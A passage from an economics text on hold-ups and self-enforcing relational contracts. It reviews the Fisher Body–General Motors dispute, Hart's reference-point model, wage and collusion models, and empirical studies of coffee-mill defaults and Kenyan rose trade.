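Other firms in Alcoa's position lost in court. Teitelbaum discussed a 1975 case in which Union Carbide had promised to supply ethanol under a price ceiling. Its costs rose from 21.2 to 37.2 cents a gallon, but it could charge only 26.5 cents. The court made it keep the contract even though it faced a loss of $5.8 million. Another court held Gulf Oil to a jet fuel contract with Eastern Air Lines after an index in the contract stopped reflecting the price of much of the oil on the market. Gulf had failed to prove that it was losing money. A supplier therefore can't count on a judge to bring an agreement back within its range after a shock.

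### General Motors and Fisher Body

In the best-known supposed hold-up, Fisher Body is said to have exploited its ten-year contract with General Motors. Klein has explained the case in more than one way. Klein (2000) argued in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* that the contract worked well from 1919 to 1924 and broke down in 1925 and 1926, after General Motors' demand for bodies had grown much faster than either side expected.

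The contract set the price of a body at Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6%, which was presumably meant to cover Fisher's capital and overheads. Suppose a body costs Fisher $100 in labour and materials. General Motors pays $117.60, which leaves Fisher $17.60. If Fisher builds a modern plant that cuts the variable cost to $90, the price falls to $105.84 and Fisher keeps only $15.84, from which it must also pay for the plant. General Motors saves $11.76 per body, more than the $10 cut in Fisher's variable cost. Fisher would therefore rather not build the plant, and its reluctance would cost General Motors more as orders grew.

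The orders grew quickly in the mid-1920s. Brooks's *The holdup game* describes how closed cars outsold open ones for the first time in 1923. In the 1924 recession, General Motors' sales and profits fell by a quarter, while Hudson and Chrysler increased their sales with new closed models that had Fisher bodies. General Motors responded by scheduling many more closed cars for 1925, and Fisher had to expand to supply the bodies. General Motors wanted a large new body plant in Flint, Michigan, next to its Buick factory. The Fisher brothers, who ran the body company, preferred to enlarge their Detroit plants and ship the bodies to Flint. The contract did not settle where new plants should go or who should pay for them.

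Klein reads this as a hold-up. In his view, the surge in demand had raised Fisher's gain from exploiting General Motors' promise to buy from it above Fisher's private enforcement capital. In 1926 General Motors bought the 40% of Fisher it did not already own. Klein thinks it did so mainly to end the hold-up, and that the purchase included a side payment to Fisher.

### Did Fisher hold up General Motors?

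Ronald Coase rejected this reading. He thought that contracts normally prevent hold-ups well enough that firms need not merge to avoid them, and that Fisher had not held up General Motors. Brooks quotes him calling the 1925 quarrel "a normal business dispute". Several other scholars also went back to the records, and most of what they published in 2000 was sceptical of the hold-up story.

In the account that Klein and colleagues gave in 1978, and that Klein later expanded, Fisher refused to put its plants near those of General Motors and deliberately used inefficient, labour-intensive methods, since every wasted dollar earned it another 17.6 cents. Brooks found no evidence of deliberate inefficiency and some evidence that Fisher used the best methods of its day. The claim about plant locations was wrong. By Klein's own count in 2000, Fisher built or bought 14 assembly plants between 1919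 and 1924, and 12 of them were near General Motors factories. General Motors paid for at least three of them.

Klein replied that these plants dated from the years when the agreement was working, so they could not show what happened after 1924. In 2007, however, he moved the hold-up back to 1922, when General Motors wanted new body plants next to its Chevrolet factories. In this version, General Motors ended up paying half of the additional capital, but 1922 falls within the period when, by his earlier account, the contract worked well.

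The critics also questioned whether Fisher's investments were tied to General Motors. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber pointed out that closed bodies at the time still had wooden frames, which did not require the specialised equipment that all-metal bodies later did. Klein answered that closed bodies required much more specialised investment than the open bodies they replaced, and that a plant built next to one customer's factory is worth less to other customers.

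General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, but Klein explains that it could not simply order Fisher to build in Flint because its shares were in a voting trust whose four trustees, one of them Fred Fisher, had to agree unanimously. The trust ran only until October 1924, however, so it cannot explain why General Motors did not outvote the Fishers in 1925. Brooks suggests instead that Fisher's minority shareholders would have objected if the company had made an expensive move to benefit its largest shareholder without adequate compensation.

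Fisher also had ordinary reasons to resist. It supplied other carmakers from Detroit and risked losing them if it moved its main operations to Flint. Its contract with General Motors had only four years left, after which nothing would protect the new plant. Brooks therefore thinks it was reasonable for Fisher to ask for compensation, and he makes a similar argument about 1922. He adds that General Motors was less trapped than Klein suggests, because the contract allowed it to acquire the right to use other suppliers or make its own bodies if Fisher could not meet its needs.

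The sociologist Robert Freeland concluded that the Fisher brothers held up General Motors only after the merger, when they were its employees. In 1934 they threatened to leave together, which William du Pont called "almost a hold up". If Freeland is right, buying a partner does not remove the risk of hold-up, because the people whose skills the buyer needs can still leave.

Klein's reasoning about the two edges does not depend on any of this, and the Alcoa case is better evidence for it. Even on Coase's reading of the Fisher case, an unforeseen rise in demand made the two firms' terms unsuitable, and they replaced them within about two years. But if the critics are right, the case does not show that one firm exploited the other, or that this was why they merged. The case also reveals a weakness in how economists apply the idea. Klein placed the breakdown at different times in different papers,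 and each time concluded that the relationship had left its self-enforcing range. Nobody had measured Fisher's hold-up gain or its private enforcement capital beforehand. If economists locate the edge only after an agreement has broken, they can use the theory to explain almost any breakdown but not to predict the next one.

### How bad feeling creates a range

Klein explains why a party might forgo a profitable hold-up, but not why a hold-up would be wasteful. Two firms that can see one coming should be able to agree on a new price without wasting anything. In standard models of hold-up they do, so the self-enforcing range shrinks to a single price, and any change in conditions leads one side to demand new terms.

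Oliver Hart and John Moore suggested in 2008 that people treat a contract as a reference point. If they get what they feel it entitles them to, they are willing to help their partner in small ways that nobody could write down, such as passing on useful information or answering calls promptly, but if they feel cheated, they perform only grudgingly. The model did not allow for hold-ups. Hart added them in *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (2009) and derived a range of prices that he identified with Klein's. Scott Masten had derived a similar range in 1988 by simply assuming that hold-ups are costly.

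In Hart's model, a buyer and a seller agree on a price before they know what the product will be worth to the buyer or cost the seller. Once they learn the value and cost, either can threaten to withhold all cooperation unless the other agrees to a better price. They can still negotiate a new deal, but the victim sees the threat as hostile, and afterwards each does only what the new contract requires, which destroys a fraction λ of the gains from trade. They split whatever remains above their outside options equally.

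Suppose the product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, the contract price is 70, each side has an outside option of 10, and λ is 0.2. If both keep to the contract, each earns 30. If either holds up the other, the gains from trade fall from 60 to 48 and each earns 24, so neither would do it. The seller would gain from a hold-up only if the contract price were below 64, and the buyer only if it were above 76. The range between these prices is 12, which is λ times the original gains from trade.

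Now suppose the product turns out to be worth 140. Under the contract, the buyer would earn 70 and the seller still only 30. A hold-up would reduce the total gains from 100 to 80 but leave each side with 40, so the seller holds up the buyer, gaining 10 while the buyer loses 30. With a price of 70 and the seller's cost unchanged, the value to the buyer can range from 90 to 115 without causing a hold-up. If the value stays at 100, the seller's cost can range from 25 to 50.

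If bad feeling destroyed 40% of the gains instead of 20%, the value could rise to 140 before the seller had reason to demand more. Partners who depend heavily on each other's goodwill can therefore withstand larger shocks, but they lose more if the agreement breaks.

In this model, a rise in the product's value tempts the seller, who feels underpaid, whereas in the aluminium example a high price tempted the buyer, who could insist on the contract. The difference arises because Hart assumes that no outsider, including a court, can tell who started a hold-up. Nobody therefore pays damages for it, and the original contract does not really bind either side. Alcoa and Essex showed both kinds of behaviour when Essex insisted on the contract price and Alcoa, which was losing money, cut its deliveries.

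The two examples also differ in how much harm a hold-up does. In the aluminium example, a side payment of about $1 million keeps the relationship going at a gap of $6. In the example based on Hart's model, the buyer would pay the seller a little over 10 to prevent a hold-up that would cost it 30. Hart assumes that this would not work, because the buyer would feel threatened into paying and the relationship would sour anyway. His evidence for this is thin. He cites experiments on how people return good and bad treatment, and a newspaper report that the renegotiation of a large buyout in 2007 caused considerable bad feeling. The assumption is more plausible for people who work together every day than for large companies that can replace the negotiators. If managers can get over a hold-up, λ is close to zero and even a small shock will lead to new terms, but the new terms will cost the parties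 very little.

Hart also shows that a shock does less damage if it improves the buyer's alternatives along with the value of the product. Suppose that when the value rises from 100 to 140, the buyer's outside option rises from 10 to 30, perhaps because other suppliers' products have become more useful too. The buyer would then have less to lose by walking away, so the seller would get only 30 from a hold-up, the same as under the contract.

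## What happens when one side's outside option suddenly improves?

When one party to an agreement finds a better alternative, its partner can offer it better terms. If no terms satisfy both, they can cut back to a less ambitious agreement that leaves less to gain by cheating. If that fails too, the relationship ends.

In the earlier example, A and B each earn 10 a period by cooperating and would earn 6 apart. Either could gain 12 by cheating once. With a discount factor of 0.8, an extra 1 in every later period is worth 4 today, so each stays honest only if cooperating earns it at least 3 a period more than its outside option. Suppose a bank pays out their shares automatically, so neither can cheat by withholding money and the one-time gain stays at 12. Then someone makes A a lasting offer that raises its outside option.

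| A's outside option | Joint surplus | A's share of the 20 must be | B must cede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 9 to 11 | Nothing |
| 7 | 7 | 10 to 11 | Nothing |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 to 11 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 11 | Exactly 1 |
| Above 8 | Less than 6 | No share works | No concession works |

At 7.5, A still earns more with B than the offer would pay, so it has no reason to leave. But A would no longer lose enough from B's departure to stop it from cheating.

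B can't credibly cede more than 1 a period, although it would be willing to. If A's outside option were 8.5, B would rather give A 11.5 and keep 8.5 than separate and earn 6. But the extra 2.5 a period would be worth only 10 to B today, less than the 12 it could gain by cheating, so A would have no reason to trust it. The same problem can arise when A's outside option is 7.5. If A pushes for 2 a period, B might agree, and then B would be the one to cheat.

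### The terms shift

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) works out how far the terms should move. It studies a firm and a worker who can each leave freely and trade at a market wage that varies randomly. The worker dislikes risk and the firm is indifferent to it, so both can gain if the firm pays a steadier wage than the market does. As Fahn and colleagues explain, a worker who leaves during a boom loses protection in the next downturn, and a firm that cuts the wage in a downturn loses the chance to pay less than the market wage in the next boom.

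Each market wage has a range of contract wages around it at which neither side leaves. In the best self-enforcing contract, the wage stays the same until it falls outside the current range, and then changes just enough to return to it.

In a made-up example, a worker earns 20 when the market wage is also 20, and both sides will accept anything from 18 to 22. The market wage then jumps to 26, and the range becomes 23 to 28. The firm raises the worker's wage only to 23, the bottom of the new range. When the market wage falls back to 20, the firm cuts the worker's wage to 22, the top of the original range, so the worker still earns 2 more than before the market wage rose.

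B may also find that a concession is hard to reverse. If A's outside option rises to 7.5, the smallest sufficient change gives A 10.5. If the option then falls back to 6, A's share can be anywhere from 9 to 11, and under the same rule it stays at 10.5. It would fall only if B's alternatives improved as well. With an outside option of 7, for example, B would need 10, and A's share would return to 10. (This assumes that each change surprises both parties and that they expect it to last.)

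In this kind of contract, the terms before the shock no longer matter once one side has been on the point of leaving. A worker who had earned 19 before the boom would also get 23 during it and 22 afterwards. Thomas and Worrall call this "amnesia" in their 2014 paper. They found that it generally disappears when both sides are risk-averse and invest in a joint project, and they note that contracts without amnesia fit the evidence better.

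The case for the smallest possible change depends on the worker's dislike of risk, which makes every wage change costly. If A and B care only about their average incomes, a concession of 1 protects the agreement as well as a concession of 0.5, and they have to bargain over the difference. *Wage Adjustment in Efficient Long-Term Employment Relationships* (Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues, 2023) also models wages that change when a worker receives an outside offer, and these changes keep worthwhile relationships going.

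The timing of a concession matters too. A higher share this period does nothing to stop A from cheating this period, because the bank pays it either way. Only a promise about later periods gives A more to lose. Thomas and Worrall (2010) describe a more general version, called backloading. Moving payments into the future at the same present value costs the payer nothing, but it gives the recipient a growing reason to stay honest. The recipient must still be able to trust the payer, and B can promise A no more than 11 a period.

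An enforceable contract could remove the temptation without changing the terms. Fahn and colleagues consider a worker who leaves for a higher wage, where the firm must pay a replacement that same higher wage. Under the usual rule, a court would make the worker pay the firm the difference between the two wages, which would cancel the worker's gain. But employment contracts generally let either side leave without paying damages.

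### Cooperation shrinks

Once A's outside option passes 8, A and B can't keep the full agreement, but they may be able to keep part of it. Suppose they can switch to an agreement that brings in 18 a period and leaves each of them 6 to gain by cheating. Each then needs only 1.5 a period above its outside option. If A's outside option is 8.5, A needs 10 and B needs 7.5, which makes 17.5, so the agreement holds. It fails once A's outside option passes 9. The less demanding agreement in the earlier example, which paid each of them 8 and left each 4 to gain by cheating, fails once A's outside option passes 8, just as the full agreement does, because it gives up too much income for the temptation it removes.

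Both parties may have to invest less even if only one gains a better outside option. In Thomas and Worrall's 2010 model of a joint project, if the two parties cannot sustain efficient investment, both eventually invest too little and are then on the point of breaking the agreement.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, explained why partners may cooperate less just when cooperation is most profitable. They studied firms that tacitly collude to keep prices high and then face a boom in demand. The boom raises the one-time gain from cheating, not the value of the outside option, but it creates the same problem as a better outside option because the future loss from cheating no longer outweighs the gain.

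*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), an earlier version of the paper, assumes that every firm sees how strong demand is before it sets its price. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market for one period, after which they all sell at cost forever. The gain from undercutting rises with current demand, but the punishment depends on average future profits, which a boom doesn't change because demand next period doesn't depend on demand today. A large enough boom therefore makes undercutting worthwhile.

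For example, suppose two firms can each earn 10 in a normal period and 30 in a boom, which happens one period in ten. Their discount factor is two-thirds, so a loss of 1 in every later period is worth 2 today. With full collusion they would earn 12 each on average, and a cheat would lose future profits worth 24. That is enough to deter cheating in normal periods, when undercutting gains 10, but not in a boom, when it gains 30. The firms can prevent this by charging less in booms and earning only 22.5 each. Average profits then fall to 11.25 and the future loss falls to 22.5, which equals the gain from undercutting in a boom.

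The firms thus reduce the temptation in advance, and in the model nobody ever cheats. Above a certain level of demand, each firm's profit can rise no further without making undercutting worthwhile, so a bigger boom means a lower price. But if the firms can choose only between the monopoly price and all-out competition, they have to compete in every large boom, which also leaves them with less to lose by cheating in normal periods. Partners who can agree on intermediate terms can keep more of their cooperation.

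These results are strongest when firms compete on price and each extra unit costs the same to produce. If firms choose quantities instead, higher demand can make cheating less attractive. A boom that both firms expect to last is also less dangerous, because it raises the future profits a firm would lose by cheating.

Rotemberg and Saloner found some support in the records of the railways that carried grain from Chicago to New York. The worst price wars of 1880–1886 came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years in which the railways carried the most grain. Low rail rates may have attracted some of that traffic, so the figures do not prove that high demand started the price wars. Better evidence is that ice or other obstacles closed the competing lake route for 58 to 69 days of the shipping season in those years. But the route was also closed for 58 days in 1883, when there was no price war.

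### The relationship ends

If A's outside option rises above 9, even the reduced agreement fails. At 9.5, for example, A and B separate and earn a total of 15.5 a period, although they could earn 20 together. B bears most of the 4.5 loss, since its income falls from 10 to 6 while A's falls only to 9.5. Separation would raise their combined income only if A's outside option exceeded 14, so between 9 and 14 they separate even though staying together would earn them more in total.

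*Contractual Fragility, Job Destruction, and Business Cycles* (Ramey and Watson, 1997) presents a theory of job losses based on such breakups. In the model, a fall in productivity can end a job at a cost to both the firm and the worker, even though they can renegotiate the wage as often as they like. As Den Haan and Sedlacek (2014) describe the framework, neither side can commit to high effort.

Renegotiation can't prevent the loss because a new wage only divides the surplus differently. A fall in joint income reduces the surplus as much as an equal rise in one party's outside option. If A's and B's outside options stayed at 6 each and their joint income fell from 20 to 17.5, the surplus would be 5.5 a period. That is worth 22 today, too little to cover their combined gains from cheating, which would still be 24.

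Ramey and Watson trace this fragility to an earlier choice by firms. A firm can make a job more robust by investing in something that is valuable only within the relationship, but the investment is costly. Suppose A and B could spend 8 on equipment that adds 1 to their joint income each period and is worthless if they separate. The extra income is worth 5, so they would lose 3 if nothing else happened. But with the equipment, the full agreement would fail at an outside option of 9 instead of 8.

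Now suppose there is some chance that A's outside option will rise to 8.5 immediately after they buy the equipment, and that no smaller agreement is available. If it does rise, the equipment preserves a relationship that earns 6.5 a period more than separation, worth 32.5 in all. They should buy the equipment only if the chance of the rise is above about 11%. If the chance is smaller, they do better to accept that the agreement may break.

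In Ramey and Watson's simulations, such breakups greatly magnify a shock's effect on total output, and the effect persists. This makes sense because a one-period shock can destroy a job that takes much longer to replace. It is less clear that breakups must be concentrated in recessions. Workers who expect to lose their jobs in the next recession also value those jobs less during a boom, so they may be hard to motivate then too.

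A relationship can also end unnecessarily because its terms don't change. When A's outside option is 7.5, a concession of 0.5 from B would be enough to stop A from cheating, but A would cheat without it. *A Theory of Labor Markets with Inefficient Turnover* (Blanco, Drenik and colleagues, 2024) models jobs in which wages are rigid and neither side can commit to staying. Flexible wages would help in such cases, but not in Ramey and Watson's model, where wages are already flexible.

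A party may also lack the money for a concession. *Contract-Theoretic Approaches to Wages and Displacement* (den Haan, Ramey and Watson) considers workers with little ready money, as well as agreements that nobody can fully enforce. A worker might be willing to take a pay cut now to keep a good job, but be unable to live on what is left.

### How long the improvement lasts

A permanent rise in A's outside option to anything above 7 makes A cheat unless B concedes something. A temporary rise can be much larger without making A cheat. If the better offer is available only in the period after A cheats, A loses the difference between 10 and the offer in that period, and 4 in every period after that. The present value of this loss is 0.8 × (10 − offer) + 12.8. As long as the offer is no higher than 11, the loss is at least 12 and A stays honest, even if the offer exceeds the 10 it earns with B.

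| How long the better offer lasts | Highest offer at which A stays honest |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 11 |
| 2 periods | 8.8 |
| 3 periods | 8.0 |
| 5 periods | 7.5 |
| 10 periods | 7.1 |
| Permanently | 7 |

B can also respond to a temporary offer with a temporary concession. If A could earn 12 for one period, B could prevent cheating by ceding 1 in that period and then returning to the old terms. An offer that lasts ten periods is almost as dangerous as a permanent one, because A gives little weight to what happens after that.

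Expecting a shock can break an agreement before the shock arrives. Suppose that in every period A might receive an offer good enough to end the relationship. Once that happens, A and B will be no better off for having cooperated earlier, so each counts only on the periods before the offer comes. If the chance of an offer is 6.25% per period, their effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.9375 = 0.75, the lowest at which the agreement holds. If the chance is any higher, they will cheat now, while A's outside option is still 6. The size of the expected offer makes no difference as long as it would end the relationship, because A would receive it whether or not it had cheated.

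The expected offer does much less harm if the parties are confident that they would adjust the split. Suppose it would permanently raise A's outside option to 8, and both know that B would then give A 1 a period. A would earn 11 by staying in the agreement and 8 by leaving, while B would earn 9 by staying and 6 if the agreement ended. Each would still have 3 a period to lose, which is just enough to deter cheating, so the agreement holds today however likely the offer is.

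A known end date is worse for an agreement than an uncertain one. If the relationship has a 5% chance of ending each period, it will last 20 periods on average, and A and B can keep the agreement because another period is always likely. If they know that A will leave after exactly 20 periods, the agreement in theory unravels from the last period back to the first, like any agreement with a fixed end.

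### When only one side knows about the offer

B may know what A could earn elsewhere only from what A says. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a case where the firm knows its own outside option but the workers do not. The firm may exaggerate or understate that option, depending on who proposes the terms.

If the workers propose the terms, a firm with poor alternatives wants them to think it has good ones, so that they will demand less. Suppose a firm could earn either 6 or 8 a period elsewhere. If the workers knew which, they would leave it with only that amount. A firm with an outside option of 6 therefore gains 2 in every later period if the workers believe its option is 8. At a discount factor of 0.8, this gain is worth 8 today. The workers could get the firm to reveal that its option is 6 only by offering at least 8 extra now, but a firm with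 an option of 8 would accept that offer too.

Halac found that if the discount factor is above one-half, the workers always offer terms that a firm with good alternatives would accept, and every firm accepts them. The relationship survives, but its incentives are as weak as they would have to be if the firm had good alternatives. If the discount factor is one-half or less and the workers think good alternatives are unlikely, they make a tougher offer. A firm with good alternatives rejects it, and both sides lose one period, as in a strike. Afterwards, the firm gets terms that reflect its better alternatives.

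A firm that proposes the terms and has good alternatives prefers to hide those alternatives. It wants workers to believe that it values the relationship highly, because they will then work hard for a promised bonus that it can refuse to pay. If the workers think the firm probably has poor alternatives, it may promise gradually larger bonuses as it keeps its earlier promises. The workers' trust grows, but under some conditions the chance that the firm will break its next promise grows too. If the workers are more suspicious from the start, even a firm with poor alternatives offers only small bonuses, because proving that it means to stay would cost too much.

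A partner who says nothing about a new opportunity can be more dangerous than one who uses it to ask for more. Halac mentions that when Eastman Kodak's workers worried about restructuring and a possible takeover, the company introduced a formal plan guaranteeing severance pay and other benefits.

The firm can't fully reveal its outside option through its choice of contract. The option affects its income only when it isn't working with its partner, so while both sides keep an agreement, a firm with good alternatives earns the same as one with poor alternatives. Only a rejected offer or a broken promise can fully show which kind of firm it is.

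Private information is less of a problem if the firm's outside option changes at random every period. Today's outside option then doesn't help predict the next one, so the value of future cooperation doesn't depend on what the firm could earn elsewhere today. Halac found that no firm breaks its promises in this case, although workers may still make an offer that a firm will reject if it has a good alternative that period.

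In Halac's model, a rejected offer costs only one period, because she assumes that the two sides do not treat hard bargaining as a reason to separate. If refusing a request can end the relationship, a partner who cannot check the other's claim may lose an agreement that it could have saved. Suppose A says its outside option has risen permanently to 8 and asks B for 1 more a period. B's future is worth 45 if it agrees. If it refuses, its future is worth 50 if A was lying and 30 if A was telling the truth and the relationship ends. B should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance that A is telling the truth is less than one in four. If the claim turns out to be true, both lose a relationship that a concession of 1 would have preserved. (If being cheated also costs B something, it should refuse only when it is more doubtful still.)

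Grossman, Hart and Maskin studied one way to discourage false claims. In their model, a firm knows more than its workers about how much their labour is worth and could claim that business is bad to cut their pay. The best contract ties the wage to the number of people the firm employs, so the firm can't lower pay and keep everyone working. As a result, some shocks reduce employment that would not have done so if the workers had known the truth. The contract discourages false claims only because the firm loses money when it has to cut jobs that are still productive. A claim about an outside offer is harder to test in this way, since A would earn nothing from the offer unless it left.

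## What have real shocks done to informal agreements?

Outsiders can seldom see what a partner could earn elsewhere, so economists test the theory by looking for markets with a public price. Coffee has a futures exchange in New York, and the Netherlands holds daily flower auctions. Anyone who knows the terms of a private deal in these trades can work out roughly what a seller would gain by breaking it. Exporters and their foreign buyers also get little help from courts, so they depend on future business, much as the theory assumes.

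### When the market price jumps

Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, tested Klein's idea that a large enough change in conditions pushes an agreement outside its self-enforcing range. They used a lender's records of 967 loans made over 12 years to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before the harvest, a mill promises to deliver a set amount of coffee to a foreign buyer on a later date. The lender advances the mill 40% to 70% of the value of the promised coffee, and the mill uses the money to buy coffee cherries from farmers. After the harvest, the mill ships the processed coffee and the buyer repays the lender directly.

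The firms sign formal contracts, but people in the trade interviewed for the study said that enforcing one against a mill is almost impossible. A mill that sells the promised coffee to someone else mainly risks losing the buyer, the lender and its reputation.

About 45% of the contracts fixed the price in advance. The rest were indexed, meaning the buyer paid the market price at delivery plus or minus a fixed amount. Suppose a mill has promised 100,000 pounds of coffee at a fixed $1.50 a pound, and the market price is $1.80 when the coffee is ready. The mill could gain $30,000 by selling it to someone else. If the contract instead paid 5 cents less than the market price, the mill could gain only $5,000 by selling elsewhere, however high the market went. An unexpected price rise should therefore increase defaults on fixed-price contracts but not on indexed ones.

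The price rise has to be unexpected because the parties will have allowed for any rise they could foresee. The measure of surprise is the market price at delivery divided by the futures price quoted for that date when the mill signed. This ratio averaged 1.19, so coffee was worth on average 19% more at delivery than traders had predicted.

When the price ended up 10% higher relative to the forecast, the default rate on fixed-price contracts rose by about 3 percentage points, a large effect given that only 12.7% of these contracts were in default overall. The estimated effect for indexed contracts was close to zero.

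Most of the effect came from very large surprises. Defaults climbed steeply when the price was 50% to 80% above the forecast, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without the quarter of contracts with the largest surprises. We would expect this if each mill had an edge, as Alcoa and Essex did, but at a price that varied from mill to mill. A bigger surprise would then lead more mills to default.

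The data show only one of the two edges. Defaults did not rise when prices fell, even though a lower price should tempt buyers to abandon a fixed-price contract and buy more cheaply elsewhere. Buyers usually hedge with a futures position that offsets their losses on the coffee if the price drops. A buyer who then refused the coffee might be unable to meet other obligations that a court would enforce.

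Some mills asked for a better price instead of defaulting. One buyer said it agreed to most such requests because enforcing the contract was almost impossible and finding another supplier was not always a good choice. Buyers still took a request as a sign that the mill was unreliable, which fits Hart's assumption that renegotiation causes bad feeling. If the buyer pays more and the lender is repaid on time, the loan records show nothing unusual. The default rate therefore understates how often a price rise made the original terms unworkable.

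### Unwilling or unable?

A mill that defaults after a price rise may have been unable to deliver. When the world price goes up, farmers charge more for cherries, but a mill with a fixed-price contract earns no more for its coffee, so it may run out of money before it can fill the order. A mill with an indexed contract is protected because its income rises too. Comparing the two kinds of contract therefore can't show whether the defaulting mills were unable to deliver or unwilling.

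To separate the two, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at price rises after the harvest. By then a mill has paid its farmers almost everything it owes them but still has to ship about half the coffee it has promised. A higher price can no longer raise the mill's costs for that season, but it can still make another buyer more attractive. They took weeks in which the price rose by at least 3% and compared fixed-price contracts due just before the rise with those due just after.

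| Contracts due within | Default rate if due before the rise | Increase if due after the rise | Number of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week of the rise | 0.5% | 11.8 points | 70 |
| 2 weeks | 5.5% | 14.3 points | 123 |
| 3 weeks | 7.4% | 10.5 points | 154 |

Indexed contracts showed no such increase. This is the best evidence in the study that many mills could have delivered and chose not to.

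The size of the effect is harder to believe. The paper's main estimate implies that a 3% price rise should add only about 1 percentage point to the default rate, not 10 or more. These rises may often have come when many mills were already close to defaulting, or samples this small may exaggerate the effect.

An estimated 42% to 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered but chose not to. The upper estimate comes from comparing two default rates. Mills defaulted on 14.5% of contracts when the price ended up above the forecast, and on 6.8% of the others. If the whole 7.7-point difference was strategic, it accounts for 59% of the overall default rate of 13%. Some of those mills may have defaulted because they were short of money, so the true share could be lower.

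The lower figure is based on the price rises after the harvest and on the assumption that any weekly rise of 1% to 3% had the same effect on defaults, while other price changes had none. On that basis, up to 65% of defaults after such a rise were strategic, and about 64% of loans were exposed to one, which gives 42%. Neither figure includes mills that defaulted for selfish reasons unrelated to the price.

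The lender's records also don't show whether the coffee reached the buyer. A loan counted as a default if the lender wrote it off, restructured it or was still waiting for full repayment 90 days after it was due. A mill that sold its coffee elsewhere but repaid on time would not be counted as defaulting. For about 12% of scheduled deliveries, the mill itself or a different buyer repaid the loan on time, which loan officers saw as a likely sign that the mill had failed to deliver to the original buyer. With these cases included, unexpected price rises still increased defaults only on fixed-price contracts, and the estimated share of defaults that were strategic was between 36% and 57%.

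A search for every mill that had defaulted also showed that almost none had gone out of business, which would be surprising if most had defaulted because they were in financial trouble. But a mill that had defaulted was about 7.5 percentage points less likely to receive another loan from the same lender, and its chances were worse if the price had risen unexpectedly when it defaulted. The lender may have been punishing the mill, or it may have concluded that it couldn't trust the mill. The data don't show which, but a mill that expects either has a reason to deliver.

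### How close to the edge do partners trade?

Defaults show that some agreements broke, but not how close the others were to breaking. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) estimates this for Kenyan roses, using customs records from August 2004 to August 2008 on 189 relationships between 56 growers and 71 foreign buyers.

Roses wilt within days, so a buyer can accept a shipment and then refuse to pay, claiming that the flowers arrived in poor condition. The grower can dispute this, but neither side can prove its claim. Only 32 of the 74 growers surveyed had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on quantity, quality or delivery dates. Most growers and buyers agree on a fixed price for the year, while the auction price changes every week and peaks around holidays such as Valentine's Day.

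Suppose a grower sells a buyer 100,000 roses a week at 12 cents each, and the auction price rises to 20 cents just before Valentine's Day. The grower could gain $8,000 by sending that week's roses to the auction. The buyer could gain $12,000 by taking the roses and refusing to pay. If both keep their word, the relationship must be worth at least $8,000 to the grower and $12,000 to the buyer, or $20,000 in all.

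That total is what the roses would fetch at auction. The contract price drops out for the same reason that the bonus did in the pooled condition. Putting a lower limit on the value of a relationship therefore required no information about anyone's costs or plans. The limit for each season is the most that any single week's roses in the relationship would have fetched at auction. In the season before the violence of January 2008, this limit averaged 3.84 times the relationship's average weekly revenue. The true value could be much higher, especially if a cheat could expect to get away with it for more than a week.

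The study tested whether relationships had value to spare by looking at what happened when auction prices were unexpectedly high. Suppose the relationship in the example is worth exactly $20,000 and the auction price is 25 cents. Trading the usual 100,000 roses would create a combined temptation of $25,000, more than the relationship is worth. The partners can trade only 80,000, which brings the temptation back to $20,000. If the relationship were worth $50,000, they could keep trading 100,000.

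For each 1% by which auction prices exceeded their usual level, the quantity traded fell by 0.94%, close to the 1% that the theory predicts for partners who are only just willing to keep their agreement. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.7%. But it suggests that in the weeks when cheating was most profitable, keeping the agreement was worth little more to these partners than breaking it.

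When auction prices were high, the partners did not raise the contract price by a statistically significant amount, and no more relationships ended than in other weeks. Instead, the partners traded less until the temptation to sell at auction was small enough, much as Rotemberg and Saloner's colluding firms cut their prices in a boom. But the drop in trade may have another explanation. Some growers and buyers settle perhaps a fifth of their orders as they go, and a grower might send those roses to the auction when it pays well, even if the relationship is in no danger.

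The same kind of shock ended some coffee deals but only shrank rose deals. This may be because a coffee mill commits to a certain amount months ahead, while a rose grower ships every few days and can adjust. Rose growers and buyers could also plan for the Valentine's Day peak, because the time of year and the season together explained 70% of the variation in auction prices.

Coffee mills and their partners also adjust their agreements, but they do so when they sign. Blouin and Macchiavello modeled how the parties choose a contract when they know the mill might default. If the buyer and lender think the mill has a lot to lose by defaulting, they will offer it a fixed price, though they may lend it less than it could use. If they think it has little to lose, the mill does better with an indexed contract, which leaves it exposed to price swings. The defaults on fixed-price contracts therefore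 came from the stronger relationships.

This reduced the average mill's output by an estimated 15.8%. About 35% of mills could not borrow as much as they could profitably use, and 39% had no protection against price changes. The median relationship with the buyer and lender was worth 44% of the contract's value to the mill. If the mill still had to repay its loan, that would keep it from defaulting until the market price was about 44% above the contract price, not far below the level where defaults began to climb.

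These figures depend heavily on the model, which assumes that a mill can default and keep the loan. Nearly all mills eventually repaid, so they may have valued their relationships less than the model implies. The average value, 158% of the contract, is far above the median because a minority of relationships are very valuable.

### When partners can no longer deliver as usual

While the price rises gave sellers a better alternative, the violence after Kenya's disputed election in December 2007 made it harder for rose growers to keep their promises. It broke out in January 2008, a few weeks before Valentine's Day, and affected some flower-growing regions but not others. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, and they could replace only about 5% of the absent workers. None of the 74 growers surveyed had expected the violence.

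Growers could still make most of their deliveries during the violence, but only at a cost, for example by hiring guards or setting up camps where threatened workers could stay. The violence did not give them a better long-term alternative to their buyers. The episode therefore shows how much partners will spend to maintain a relationship that has become expensive, but it provides little evidence about what they do when leaving becomes more attractive.

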